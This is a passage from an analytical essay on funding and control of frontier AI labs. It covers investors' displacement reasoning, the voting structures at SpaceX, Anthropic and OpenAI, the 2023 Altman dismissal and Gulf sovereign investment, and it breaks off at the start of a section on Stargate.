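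Two or so other foundations dropped out because they doubted the purchase would achieve anything. Kubzansky recalled them asking why Anthropic needed their money when it already had so much. But the estate was selling the shares, so none of the money went to Anthropic. This is the purest case of displacement among these examples, because the foundations could have sped up the lab only through their endorsement, and another bidder would almost certainly have bought the shares if they had stayed away.

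The same logic weakens their one threat. All three said they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values, but someone else would then own the shares, probably someone who cared less, so a sale could hurt Anthropic only by embarrassing it. They also worried that their good name might make the company look more responsible than it was. If they have kept the shares, their $7.5 million investment was worth about $200 million at the offer price.

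### The break-even calculation

An invented example shows what the displacement argument has to assume. An investor puts $10 million into a lab. Other people would have supplied 95% of it anyway, so the investment adds only $0.5 million to the lab's funding. The stake later sells for $500 million, and the investor gives all of it to safety work. The investment does more good than harm if each extra dollar for the lab does less than 1,000 times as much harm as a donated dollar does good (500 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000).

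If others would have supplied only half of the money, the lab gains $5 million and the ratio falls to 100 to 1. In general:

break-even ratio = return multiple ÷ fraction of the money that others would not have supplied

| Return on the stake | 95% replaceable | 50% replaceable | Not replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times (the example) | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 260 times (Tallinn at the offer price) | 5,200 | 520 | 260 |
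| 2.5 times | 50 | 5 | 2.5 |

Tallinn's stake does very well on this measure. Even if nobody else would have invested in his place, each dollar he invested in Anthropic would have to do 260 times as much harm as a dollar spent on safety does good for the investment to have been a mistake. This is mostly because his return was so large, and replaceability matters much less than one might expect from his argument.

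But an investor in 2021 could not know that return. Suppose the stake in the example had a one-in-20 chance of reaching $500 million and was otherwise worthless. Its average value would be $25 million, or 2.5 times the investment, so the last row of the table would apply. The investor could also have given the $10 million to safety work immediately. Subtracting that amount makes little difference to a 50-fold return but cuts the break-even ratio in the last row from 50 to 30. Defenders can fairly answer that a lab that fails also does little harm, so the chance of failure should reduce the expected harm along with the expected return.

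A more serious problem is that funding rounds don't grow smoothly. The calculation takes "95% replaceable" to mean that the lab would still get 95% of the money. For a lead investor, whose terms others follow, it may mean a 95% chance that the round goes ahead much as before and a 5% chance that it collapses. A collapse could cost the lab far more than $10 million and might even end it. The harm per dollar could then be very large, and anyone who thinks Anthropic sped up the whole industry might well put it above 1,000 to 1.

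Nobody can measure either side of the ratio. Tallinn agreed with Hsu that AI companies and their suppliers now spend about $1 trillion a year on infrastructure and training, while the world spends less than $1 billion on safety research. If an extra dollar matters less the more money a field already has, this gap favours donating to safety research over investing in a lab. The comparison applies better to an investor who buys shares today than to one who bought in 2021, when Anthropic's whole round was $124 million.

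The value of the donations is uncertain too. Tallinn says much of the technical research by safety groups has ended up helping labs make AI more capable, so he is much more confident that his giving has an effect than that the effect is good. If a donated dollar does no good on balance, no return is high enough to justify the investment. He has since moved his effort from research groups to legislators. More recently he has turned to public campaigning, because the legislative work has made little progress with the current US administration.

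### Would others have paid?

Tallinn says the founders could have raised the money just as easily without him and might even have got a better price. As he understands it, they chose people like him because they didn't want venture firms' profit motive to dominate their early strategy.

Accounts from people who raised and invested the money suggest that fundraising was harder than that. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, recalled that in 2021 "AI was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing", according to *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026). The company then had no product or revenue and was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook* reports that no venture firm led an Anthropic round until Spark Capital did in 2023, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. That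 was ten times the valuation at which Tallinn had bought.

Both accounts could be partly true. Founders who had helped build OpenAI's best-known models could probably have raised $124 million elsewhere, though more slowly or on worse terms. A lab that gets its money a year late loses a year to competitors, so even "replaceable" money can make a real difference. For Tallinn's share of the first round, 50% looks like a more reasonable guess than 95%. FTX's $500 million was much harder to replace, as it made up 86% of the second round and about 70% of what Anthropic raised in the first two rounds combined.

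By 2025 venture firms were competing to invest, so a careful investor could safely assume that someone else would have bought the same shares. Potential returns had also shrunk, so an investor can rarely make a very large return with money that others would certainly have replaced.

### The investor's name

A venture firm could have replaced the money Tallinn invested in Anthropic, but not his reputation. By 2021 he had been warning about AI for more than a decade, so his investment showed researchers who shared his concerns that he thought the lab was worth backing. The cryptographer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. One of his main reasons was that he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety.

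Tallinn concedes part of this. He says concern about appearing to approve made him hesitate, and that he discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares, who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having such investors helped Anthropic recruit.

His own remarks to Hsu suggest that the help could have been worth a lot. He argued that capable researchers prefer leaders who take the dangers of AI seriously, and that Mark Zuckerberg's willingness to pay billions for staff at Meta is some evidence that dismissing those dangers makes hiring more expensive. If so, an endorsement from the best-known investor worried about AI gave the lab a recruiting advantage that less concerned investors could not have offered, and the break-even calculation omits it.

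Tallinn's best answer is that he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest, though he allows that the difference may not have appeared yet. The founders were going to start a lab anyway, and they might have listened less to worried people who had publicly shunned it. One critic suggested that investors could announce their specific doubts before they invest, so that prospective employees know what to watch for. Investors would then lend the lab less of their reputation, and they would risk little beyond some awkwardness with the founders. Tallinn spoke publicly about his doubts only after he had invested.

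### If every cautious investor reasons this way

Each investor who relies on displacement assumes that someone else would otherwise provide the money. If the others are also cautious investors making the same assumption, together they can fund a whole lab while each believes they added almost nothing.

Suppose ten of them invest $10 million each, and each thinks that 95% of their own share is replaceable. Each is right, because the other nine would make up the difference. But if all ten refused, less cautious investors might supply only $30 million of the $100 million. In that case, the group has added $70 million to the lab's funding, 14 times the $5 million implied by their separate estimates. If each stake eventually yields $500 million, the group's break-even ratio is 5,000 ÷ 70, or about 71 to 1, instead of 1,000 to 1.

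Tallinn accepts that this is a fair criticism. He ties it to functional decision theory, which says roughly that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do, and he offers Dai's refusal as an example of acting on that principle. He also notes that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed much the same policy as his, as one would expect if the criticism is right.

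Dai said this was a misreading. He is unsure how to apply such theories to people and suspects that one person's decision is hardly ever linked to another's in the way the theories require. His reasons for refusing were simpler. He didn't want to approve of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

The criticism does not depend on the theory, though. The main AI safety donors in 2021 knew one another and often took advice from the same few people, so they could have agreed not to fund another lab. Whether they should have is a separate question. They would have given up the profits and probably their good relations with Anthropic's founders, and they could not have stopped Google from investing in 2023.

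### Owners who come to like what they own

Someone with a large stake in a lab has a financial reason to think well of it. Tallinn calls this kind of motive the most obvious explanation for why people dismiss the dangers of AI, paraphrasing Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it. He also says he is friendly with the people who run the leading labs. He says his worry about AI comes from conscious reasoning and hardly affects his everyday feelings, which govern friendships.

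His conduct is the best evidence that owning the shares has not stopped him from speaking out. He supported the 2023 letter and, in 2025, a statement against developing superintelligence without broad public support and scientific agreement. If governments had acted on either, his largest asset would very likely have lost value. In April 2026 he still put the chance of disaster at around 80% if he stopped working on the problem.

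An owner who still criticises the industry may be biased towards his own lab and treat it as the exception. Tallinn consistently describes Anthropic as the most careful lab, and he may be right, since people with no shares in it have said so too. Putting shares in a non-profit vehicle, as Moskovitz reportedly did, removes the owner's personal gain, but a charity whose grants depend on Anthropic's share price also has a reason to want the company to thrive.

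### How much of a voice the money bought

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at organizations such as the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy, to represent his concerns. Muehlhauser served until 2024. Tallinn was protecting his freedom to criticise, but he gave up the formal power that a funder is supposed to gain under the displacement argument.

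In 2026 he claimed very little influence over Anthropic. He said individual stakeholders had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that it moved so fast that it was hard to follow from Estonia. He didn't think he could make a lab do something it didn't want to do. He saw Anthropic's decision that spring to hold back Claude Mythos, its most capable model, as the first serious sign that a lab might restrain itself. When asked whether he had helped bring about that decision, he said he had not done so directly.

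Tallinn also described limits on what the labs can do. He said DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but that plan failed once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, joined the race. A lab that slows down alone now drops out. If competition dictates most of what a lab does, who owns its shares matters less, and one of the competitors Tallinn named is the company he helped to start.

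## Whether a stake gives its holder a say in the lab

Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic was worth about $15.6 billion at the listing price, yet he said in 2026 that he had very little influence over the company. Some other shareholders have far more say than the size of their investment would suggest. Share classes and charters determine who wins a formal vote, and at the largest labs most investors would lose one. But when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors who had no votes helped bring him back within five days.

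### Who owns the value and who casts the votes

The figures for SpaceX and Anthropic come mainly from their prospectuses. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its figures come from what it announced when it restructured in October 2025.

| Company | Holder | Share of the value | General votes | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, before its listing | Elon Musk | about 42% | 85.1% | Elects every director |
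| SpaceX, after its listing | Elon Musk | about 40% | 82.3% | Elects every director |
| Anthropic, after its listing | Seven founders | 9% to 10% | 50.1% through Founder LLC, about 11% through their own shares | Elect three of seven directors |
| Anthropic, after its listing | Google | almost 14% | None | None |
| Anthropic, after its listing | Amazon | A stake of similar size | None | None |
| Anthropic, after its listing | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects four of seven directors |
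| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | – | Appoints every director |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Microsoft | about 27% | – | None |

Musk's share of the votes fell only slightly when SpaceX sold stock to the public, from 85.1%, according to Axios, to 82.3%, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026). The second figure assumes that the banks bought all the extra shares offered to them, which they did. Estimates from other stages of the sale range from 79% to 83.5%. His 40% share of the company's value is also an estimate, based on the figure of about 42% that The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave in April and on new shares amounting to roughly 5% of the company.

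After the sale, each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, according to Financial Express. That percentage excludes the non-voting Class N stock that Amazon, Google and other partners hold. At the offer price, each founder's holding was worth a little under $20 billion, or about 1.3% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. Class A stock carries 49.9% of the votes, so each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% (0.032 × 0.499). If all seven voted the same way, their own shares and the Founder LLC share would give them about 61% of the votes.

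### SpaceX

Musk controls SpaceX through its Class B stock, most of which he owns. Each Class B share carries ten votes, and Class B holders also vote by themselves to elect 51% of the directors, whom they can remove too. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents pension funds and other large American shareholders, pointed out in a letter of protest to the company that Class B holders keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists.

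If a group of unhappy pension funds wanted to replace Musk as chief executive, they would need a majority of the directors, because the board makes that appointment. Musk picks 51% of the directors through his Class B shares. All shareholders vote on the rest, and he casts 82% of those votes. The other shareholders could not elect a director he opposed, so in practice no one else can remove him.

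The same votes give Musk control over any sale of SpaceX. It is a Texas company, and Texas law by default requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger. Musk holds that many himself, so he can also block a merger that every other shareholder wants. He has the same control over SpaceX's purpose, because shareholders approve changes to a company's charter.

By a rough calculation, SpaceX would have to issue nearly three new Class A shares for every existing share of any kind before Musk's votes fell below half. Even then, his Class B shares would elect most of the board.

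xAI's other funders got money out of the listing rather than a say. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already promised more than three-quarters of the proceeds, partly to repay debt that xAI investors and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners held.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and the founders win most other votes, whereas Musk holds both powers alone.

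Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. It is meant to have five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove the Class T directors but not vote on general matters. Class T directors had four of the seven board seats in the draft prospectus that The Straits Times described. Shareholders elect the other three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board.

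Founder LLC's special share, known as Class F, keeps its 50.1% because its number of votes adjusts to the number of Class A votes:

Class F votes = Class A votes × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the founders' share gains about a billion votes, which keeps it at 50.1% of the total. The seven founders each have an equal say in how to cast those votes, so Dario Amodei cannot cast them by himself. A majority of the founders normally decides, though some decisions need more. Four founders who together own a little over 5% of the company's value can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

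NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but its four directors could outvote the other three to remove him. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. The founders could not use the Class F share to block the replacements, because it carries no vote on Class T directors.

The directors, most of whom the trust chooses, must approve a merger before it goes to shareholders, where the founders can defeat it. A hostile buyer who went straight to shareholders would also fall short of a majority, because buying every Class A share, including the founders' own, would bring only 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic told investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder and had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to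 hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Under Delaware law, changing the company's public benefit purpose also requires a board proposal and then a shareholder vote.

It has never been entirely clear whether anyone can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. A post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such a power could leave the trustees with little real authority. But a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, read the company's charter as protecting the trust for as long as its special share existed, while admitting that this reading "seems crazy".

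The listing changed the terms again. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no financial value and vote only on certain special matters. He says each employee's allocation depends almost entirely on how much of their ordinary stock they have pledged to charity. Investors, including Amazon and Google, seem to have no comparable role, so a funder who disliked the trust would have to persuade the staff.

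The founders can lose their special Class F share. A founder loses their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The Straits Times reports that the count includes the founders' successors, so control could outlast the original seven founders.

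Public shareholders would then gradually elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would have three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Even if the trust no longer existed, a buyer with most of the votes would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.

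### OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. The Foundation, which succeeded the original non-profit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's sitting directors choose new ones, so nobody outside it elects its board. In October 2025 the two boards had nearly the same members, and Altman was on both.

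OpenAI Group's board can dismiss its chief executive. If it refused to, the Foundation could replace the directors, though most of them also sit on the Foundation's own board. The Foundation can also use this power to stop a sale, even if other shareholders want one. The charity's board rejected Musk's bid in February 2025.

Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, also protect OpenAI's purpose. The restructuring depended on these agreements, which let a safety committee of the Foundation stop OpenAI from releasing a model. But a scholar whom Fortune (2026) interviewed said he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

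### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who did not work at the company. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

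The directors had the legal right to do this, and investors had no right to stop them. The for-profit company that had taken investors' money answered to the non-profit's board, whose duty was to OpenAI's mission. Investors elected none of the board's members, and OpenAI advised them in its terms to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it heard the news only minutes before the public did.

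Microsoft did run the data centres that OpenAI needed, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week, "We are below them, above them, around them." Late on Sunday, after talks about Altman's return had failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft then offered jobs at matching pay to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

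Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to press reports, it had not yet sent the money and warned that Altman's departure would affect its actions. Many employees had expected to sell some of their shares within weeks and now had reason to think the deal depended on Altman.

Vinod Khosla's firm said publicly that it wanted Altman back and would support whatever he did next. In an article for The Information, Khosla blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism. Other investors asked lawyers whether they could sue the board, but none is known to have sued.

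By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories accused the board of telling OpenAI's managers that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". This position was defensible on the non-profit's own terms, since its directors had no duty to run a profitable company. But they had explained so little that most of the staff had no reason to accept such a sacrifice.

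The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which came to nothing, and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. But late on Tuesday they agreed to let Altman return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed his dismissal. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

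### Which pressure worked

The staff's threat to leave probably decided the outcome, because the directors could not run OpenAI with 50 people. A lab whose researchers leave keeps its existing models and contracts but loses most of its ability to develop new models. The directors could ignore Khosla, and a lawsuit over lost profits would have been weak because the board had no duty to make a profit.

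The investors helped make the employees' threat to resign credible. Hundreds of people can rarely resign together, because each needs a new job and has to trust the others to leave too. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed much of that risk. Thrive's planned purchase of employee shares gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back, although many were also loyal to him or angry at the board's silence, and outsiders cannot separate these motives. The purchase went ahead early in 2024.

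Microsoft's investment alone would have given it much less influence. An investor with the same financial claim but no data centres or licence could not have offered OpenAI's researchers a place to continue the same work. The episode is therefore good evidence that a supplier who employs AI researchers can put pressure on a lab, but weaker evidence that shareholders can. It also doesn't show that Microsoft could have forced OpenAI to do something its employees opposed, since Microsoft and the employees wanted the same result.

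Microsoft's only formal gain was an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it held briefly. The change in the board's membership had a lasting effect because directors choose their successors. The directors who now control OpenAI therefore owe their seats, directly or indirectly, to the settlement of November 2023. Investors and staff had no right to elect directors, but they influenced the choice of the new board by making the old board's position impossible.

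### Why weak shareholders may not protect a mission

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the episode to argue that the labs guarded against the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies with a social purpose tend to lose it. Suppose that a bidder would make a careful company careless, and offers $120 for shares that trade at $100. A shareholder who owns one share knows that it will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If the chance is one in a million, then refusing to sell costs $20 and prevents the takeover only one time in a million. It makes sense to refuse only if preventing the takeover is worth more than $20 million to that shareholder:

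$20 ÷ 0.000001 = $20 million

Most shareholders sell to a bidder, including many who would prefer the company to stay careful. Directors know this, so they drop costly principles before a bidder can exploit them.

Hart and Zingales suggest three protections: writing the purpose into the charter, giving some shares extra votes and setting up a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic has adopted a version of each through its public benefit purpose, the founders' special share and the trust. OpenAI has relied mainly on its charity's board.

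The Harvard Law Review chapter accepts that these measures weaken shareholders, but argues that they leave the company exposed to "superstakeholders", groups such as employees and cloud providers that the lab cannot do without and that also own a claim on its future profits. Frontier labs have more trouble with them than most companies because few people can do the research and few companies can supply the computing power. Anthropic's directors could face a similar threat if they tried to dismiss Amodei. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, it even gives staff a formal part in overruling the trust.

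Employees probably care less about profit than the argument implies. Some OpenAI staff gave up equity when they left to found Anthropic over a disagreement about safety. At Anthropic, votes on special matters go mainly to employees who have pledged shares to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a high share price. But their charities still gain from it, and the employees also hold unpledged shares.

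### Dependence on the next funding round

Investors can also attach conditions to their money. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, its investors reportedly won the right to claw back their money or renegotiate if OpenAI did not reorganise as a for-profit company within two years. SoftBank's March 2025 agreement allowed its $40 billion round to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025 and abolished the caps on investors' profits.

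These conditions are the clearest case of funders without board votes changing how a lab works, though their influence had limits. OpenAI had first planned to end the charity's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general. The investors paid anyway, and they gained uncapped profits while the Foundation still chose the directors.

Anthropic now has much less need of another funding round, so an investor who threatened to withhold money would have little leverage. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, on top of the $131.7 billion it held in June. Its cloud computing agreements, worth about $450 billion, commit it to paying an average of $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its cash would cover those payments for about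 four to five and a half years even if it had no sales.

Anthropic's suppliers have more leverage, because several of them also own shares in it and lend it money. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the further amount Anthropic could ask it for, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. But if Broadcom or Google used this leverage against Anthropic, it would hurt a large customer and reduce the value of its own stake. Anthropic can also play its suppliers off against one another, which OpenAI could not do in 2023, when Microsoft provided nearly all of its computing power. OpenAI has since signed up other suppliers.

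Money buys investors little say in a lab's ordinary decisions when founders or a charity control the votes. Tallinn could not get Anthropic to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, FTX's large stake had no votes, and OpenAI's founders rejected Musk's 2017 demand for control although he had supplied most of their cash. But a lab's need for money, computing power and staff can give an investor influence beyond its voting rights when the lab has no substitute for what the investor offers. Microsoft had such influence during one weekend in 2023, and OpenAI's funders had it while the company still needed tens of billions of dollars. A passive shareholder such as Schmidt has probably never had it.

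### Founder control and its critics

Founder control keeps investors from controlling the lab, but it gives that power to a small group of people who are now very rich themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but that it also concentrates decisions about safety and acceptable uses in a few hands. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders, so outsiders will have no election in which they could replace them.

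Meta is an example of what can go wrong when one person controls most of a company's votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does with a much smaller share of its stock. For years Meta resisted shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. If votes had matched stock, ordinary shareholders might still not have stopped the harm, but they would have had a better chance of forcing a debate.

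Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where family-held shares elect about 70% of the directors. The family usually argues that a newspaper needs protection from owners who care only about profit, and Anthropic's founders make a similar case. In the prospectus, the company told investors that its mission might lead it to make decisions that hurt its share price. Its examples were the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and the decision to use its computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators.

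In these examples, Anthropic lost some sales but improved its reputation with business customers and governments. An outsider can't tell how much it gave up.

The terms the founders accepted are better evidence in their favor. The Class F share pays nothing, and founders lose their part in it if they leave or sell too much stock. Seven people share control at Anthropic, while Musk alone controls SpaceX. The founders also let the trust choose most of the directors, which Musk and Zuckerberg have not done. In a statement published by Anthropic, Bernanke, who joined the trust in 2026, described this arrangement as an attempt to make sure that AI's long-run benefits far outweigh its risks.

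The trust is only a partial check on the founders. There is no public record of it removing a director or opposing the founders on a major decision, so nobody knows how it would act in a conflict. Anthropic has also put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, using an exemption for companies controlled by one group of holders. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but less suited to judging the dangers of AI.

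He also notes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic would support slowing the most advanced AI work only if the rest of the industry did the same, which bears on the founders' defence. Shareholders could not outvote the founders if the founders chose to slow down alone, so shareholder pressure is at most a small part of the reason they do not.

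## Alliances between investors, founders and states

The founders of Anthropic and the owner of SpaceX can outvote almost everyone who gives them money, but governments, chip companies and even competitors want to partner with them. Many of these partners want something that ordinary shareholders do not get, such as a supply of chips, a large customer or a closer relationship with the United States. The ruling family of Abu Dhabi wants chips, American goodwill and profit.

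### Gulf royal money

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, conceived its AI investment firm, MGX, in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). G42, the emirate's AI company, and Mubadala, one of its sovereign wealth funds, launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

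MGX bought into OpenAI in October 2024 and had invested five more times by the spring of 2026, when it helped lead a $122 billion round. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026 and so came to own shares in SpaceX. It also helped lead Anthropic's February round, joined the next in May and bought more shares at the listing. Its Anthropic stake showed a paper gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).

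Much of that gain may come from shares bought from FTX's bankruptcy estate rather than from Anthropic. According to press reports, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of the estate's stake in 2024, at roughly $3 a share after adjusting for the later split. If those shares passed to MGX, they would account for nearly $16 billion of the gain. To make $20 billion from the February round alone, MGX would have had to invest about $7 billion. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year in total.

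The UAE has money, land and energy but cannot make advanced chips, and the US government decides which countries may buy the best ones. Members of Congress worried that American technology sent to G42 would leak to US adversaries. The UAE therefore restructured G42 to satisfy US export rules and gave Microsoft a seat on its board, according to TBPN Digest's *Abu Dhabi's 'Spy Sheikh' deploys $1.4T fortune into AI* (2025). In May 2025 the two governments announced a framework under which the UAE could buy large numbers of chips. In return, it promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

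MGX's purchases fit this exchange. The fund aims to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026), a publication that promotes the UAE's case, presents this as evidence that the country is helping to keep the United States ahead. The investments also bring prestige. Abu Dhabi officials were holding an investment forum in New York on the day Anthropic listed, and one told the audience that they were "privileged to have been associated with this story".

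MGX nevertheless behaves much like an ordinary investment firm. It raised its $49 billion fund from investors in Asia, Europe and North America as well as the Gulf, and it owes them a return. In October 2026 its board discussed selling some holdings to return cash to them early, according to the state news agency WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026). Its stakes in three rival labs are a financial hedge, and they also suit a government that wants good relations with whichever lab wins. Sheikh Tahnoon has both the financial and the political interest, and so far he has not had to choose between them.

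Other Gulf states hold narrower positions. Qatar has stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, has backed xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi billionaire, came to own part of xAI through Twitter. In April 2022 he publicly rejected Elon Musk's offer for Twitter as too low, then agreed weeks later to keep his shares, worth about $1.9 billion, in the company Musk took private. His investment company, Kingdom Holding, also invested in xAI in 2024. Twitter, renamed X, has since merged into xAI, and xAI into SpaceX, so any shares he has kept are now SpaceX stock. His quick reversal suggests that he cared more about price than about who ran the company. But his money is not fully separate from the Saudi state, which detained him for almost three months in 2017 and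 2018 and whose investment fund bought about 17% of Kingdom Holding in 2022.

### Amodei's memo

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and that this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message, which Wired obtained. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The year before, he had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

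In 2024, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company on national security grounds. The American Bazaar cites this refusal as a sign of how far the company had since moved. But the refusal cost Anthropic little, because the proceeds were going to FTX's creditors, whereas in 2025 it had to weigh national security against money for itself.

The best argument for taking Gulf money is that a shareholder without a controlling vote cannot obtain the model or decide how anyone uses it, whereas a government can seize a data centre on its own territory. Amodei wanted a purely financial investment and still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf. The prospect of Gulf money evidently did not stop him from listing undemocratic countries with large data centres among those that might misuse AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026,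 a month before MGX helped to lead Anthropic's round.

He could also reason that refusing would achieve nothing, because OpenAI and xAI already had Gulf investors. Abu Dhabi would have profited from AI anyway, and Anthropic would have had less to spend than its competitors. A $20 billion gain is also only about 1.4% of the $1.4 trillion in assets that TBPN Digest says Sheikh Tahnoon controls.

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as proof that even companies that market themselves as ethical abandon their ethics when they need capital. The memo's reasoning about competitors has no obvious limit, since a lab could use it to justify taking money from almost anyone its rivals had accepted. Amodei himself saw another danger, writing that the hope of future money gives investors some soft power. An investor who may join the next round can ask for favours even without a vote. His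 answer was to take the money Anthropic could get without conditions and refuse any conditions that came later.

Amodei's case that Anthropic needed the money was reasonable in 2025 but had become much weaker by May 2026, when the company took more from MGX anyway. When he wrote the memo, Anthropic had just finished a half-year with revenue of $1.16 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, about a fourteenth of its revenue in the same months of 2026. He could not have known how easy it would be to find other money. By mid-2026, Anthropic had spent less than a tenth of everything it had raised, and American investors were competing to buy its shares.

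### Stargate

Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They said they would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, including $100 billion immediately. Oracle, SoftBank, OpenAI and MGX were to provide the initial funding, and lenders most of the rest.

| Partner | What it contributes | What it controls | What it receives |
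|---|---|---|---|
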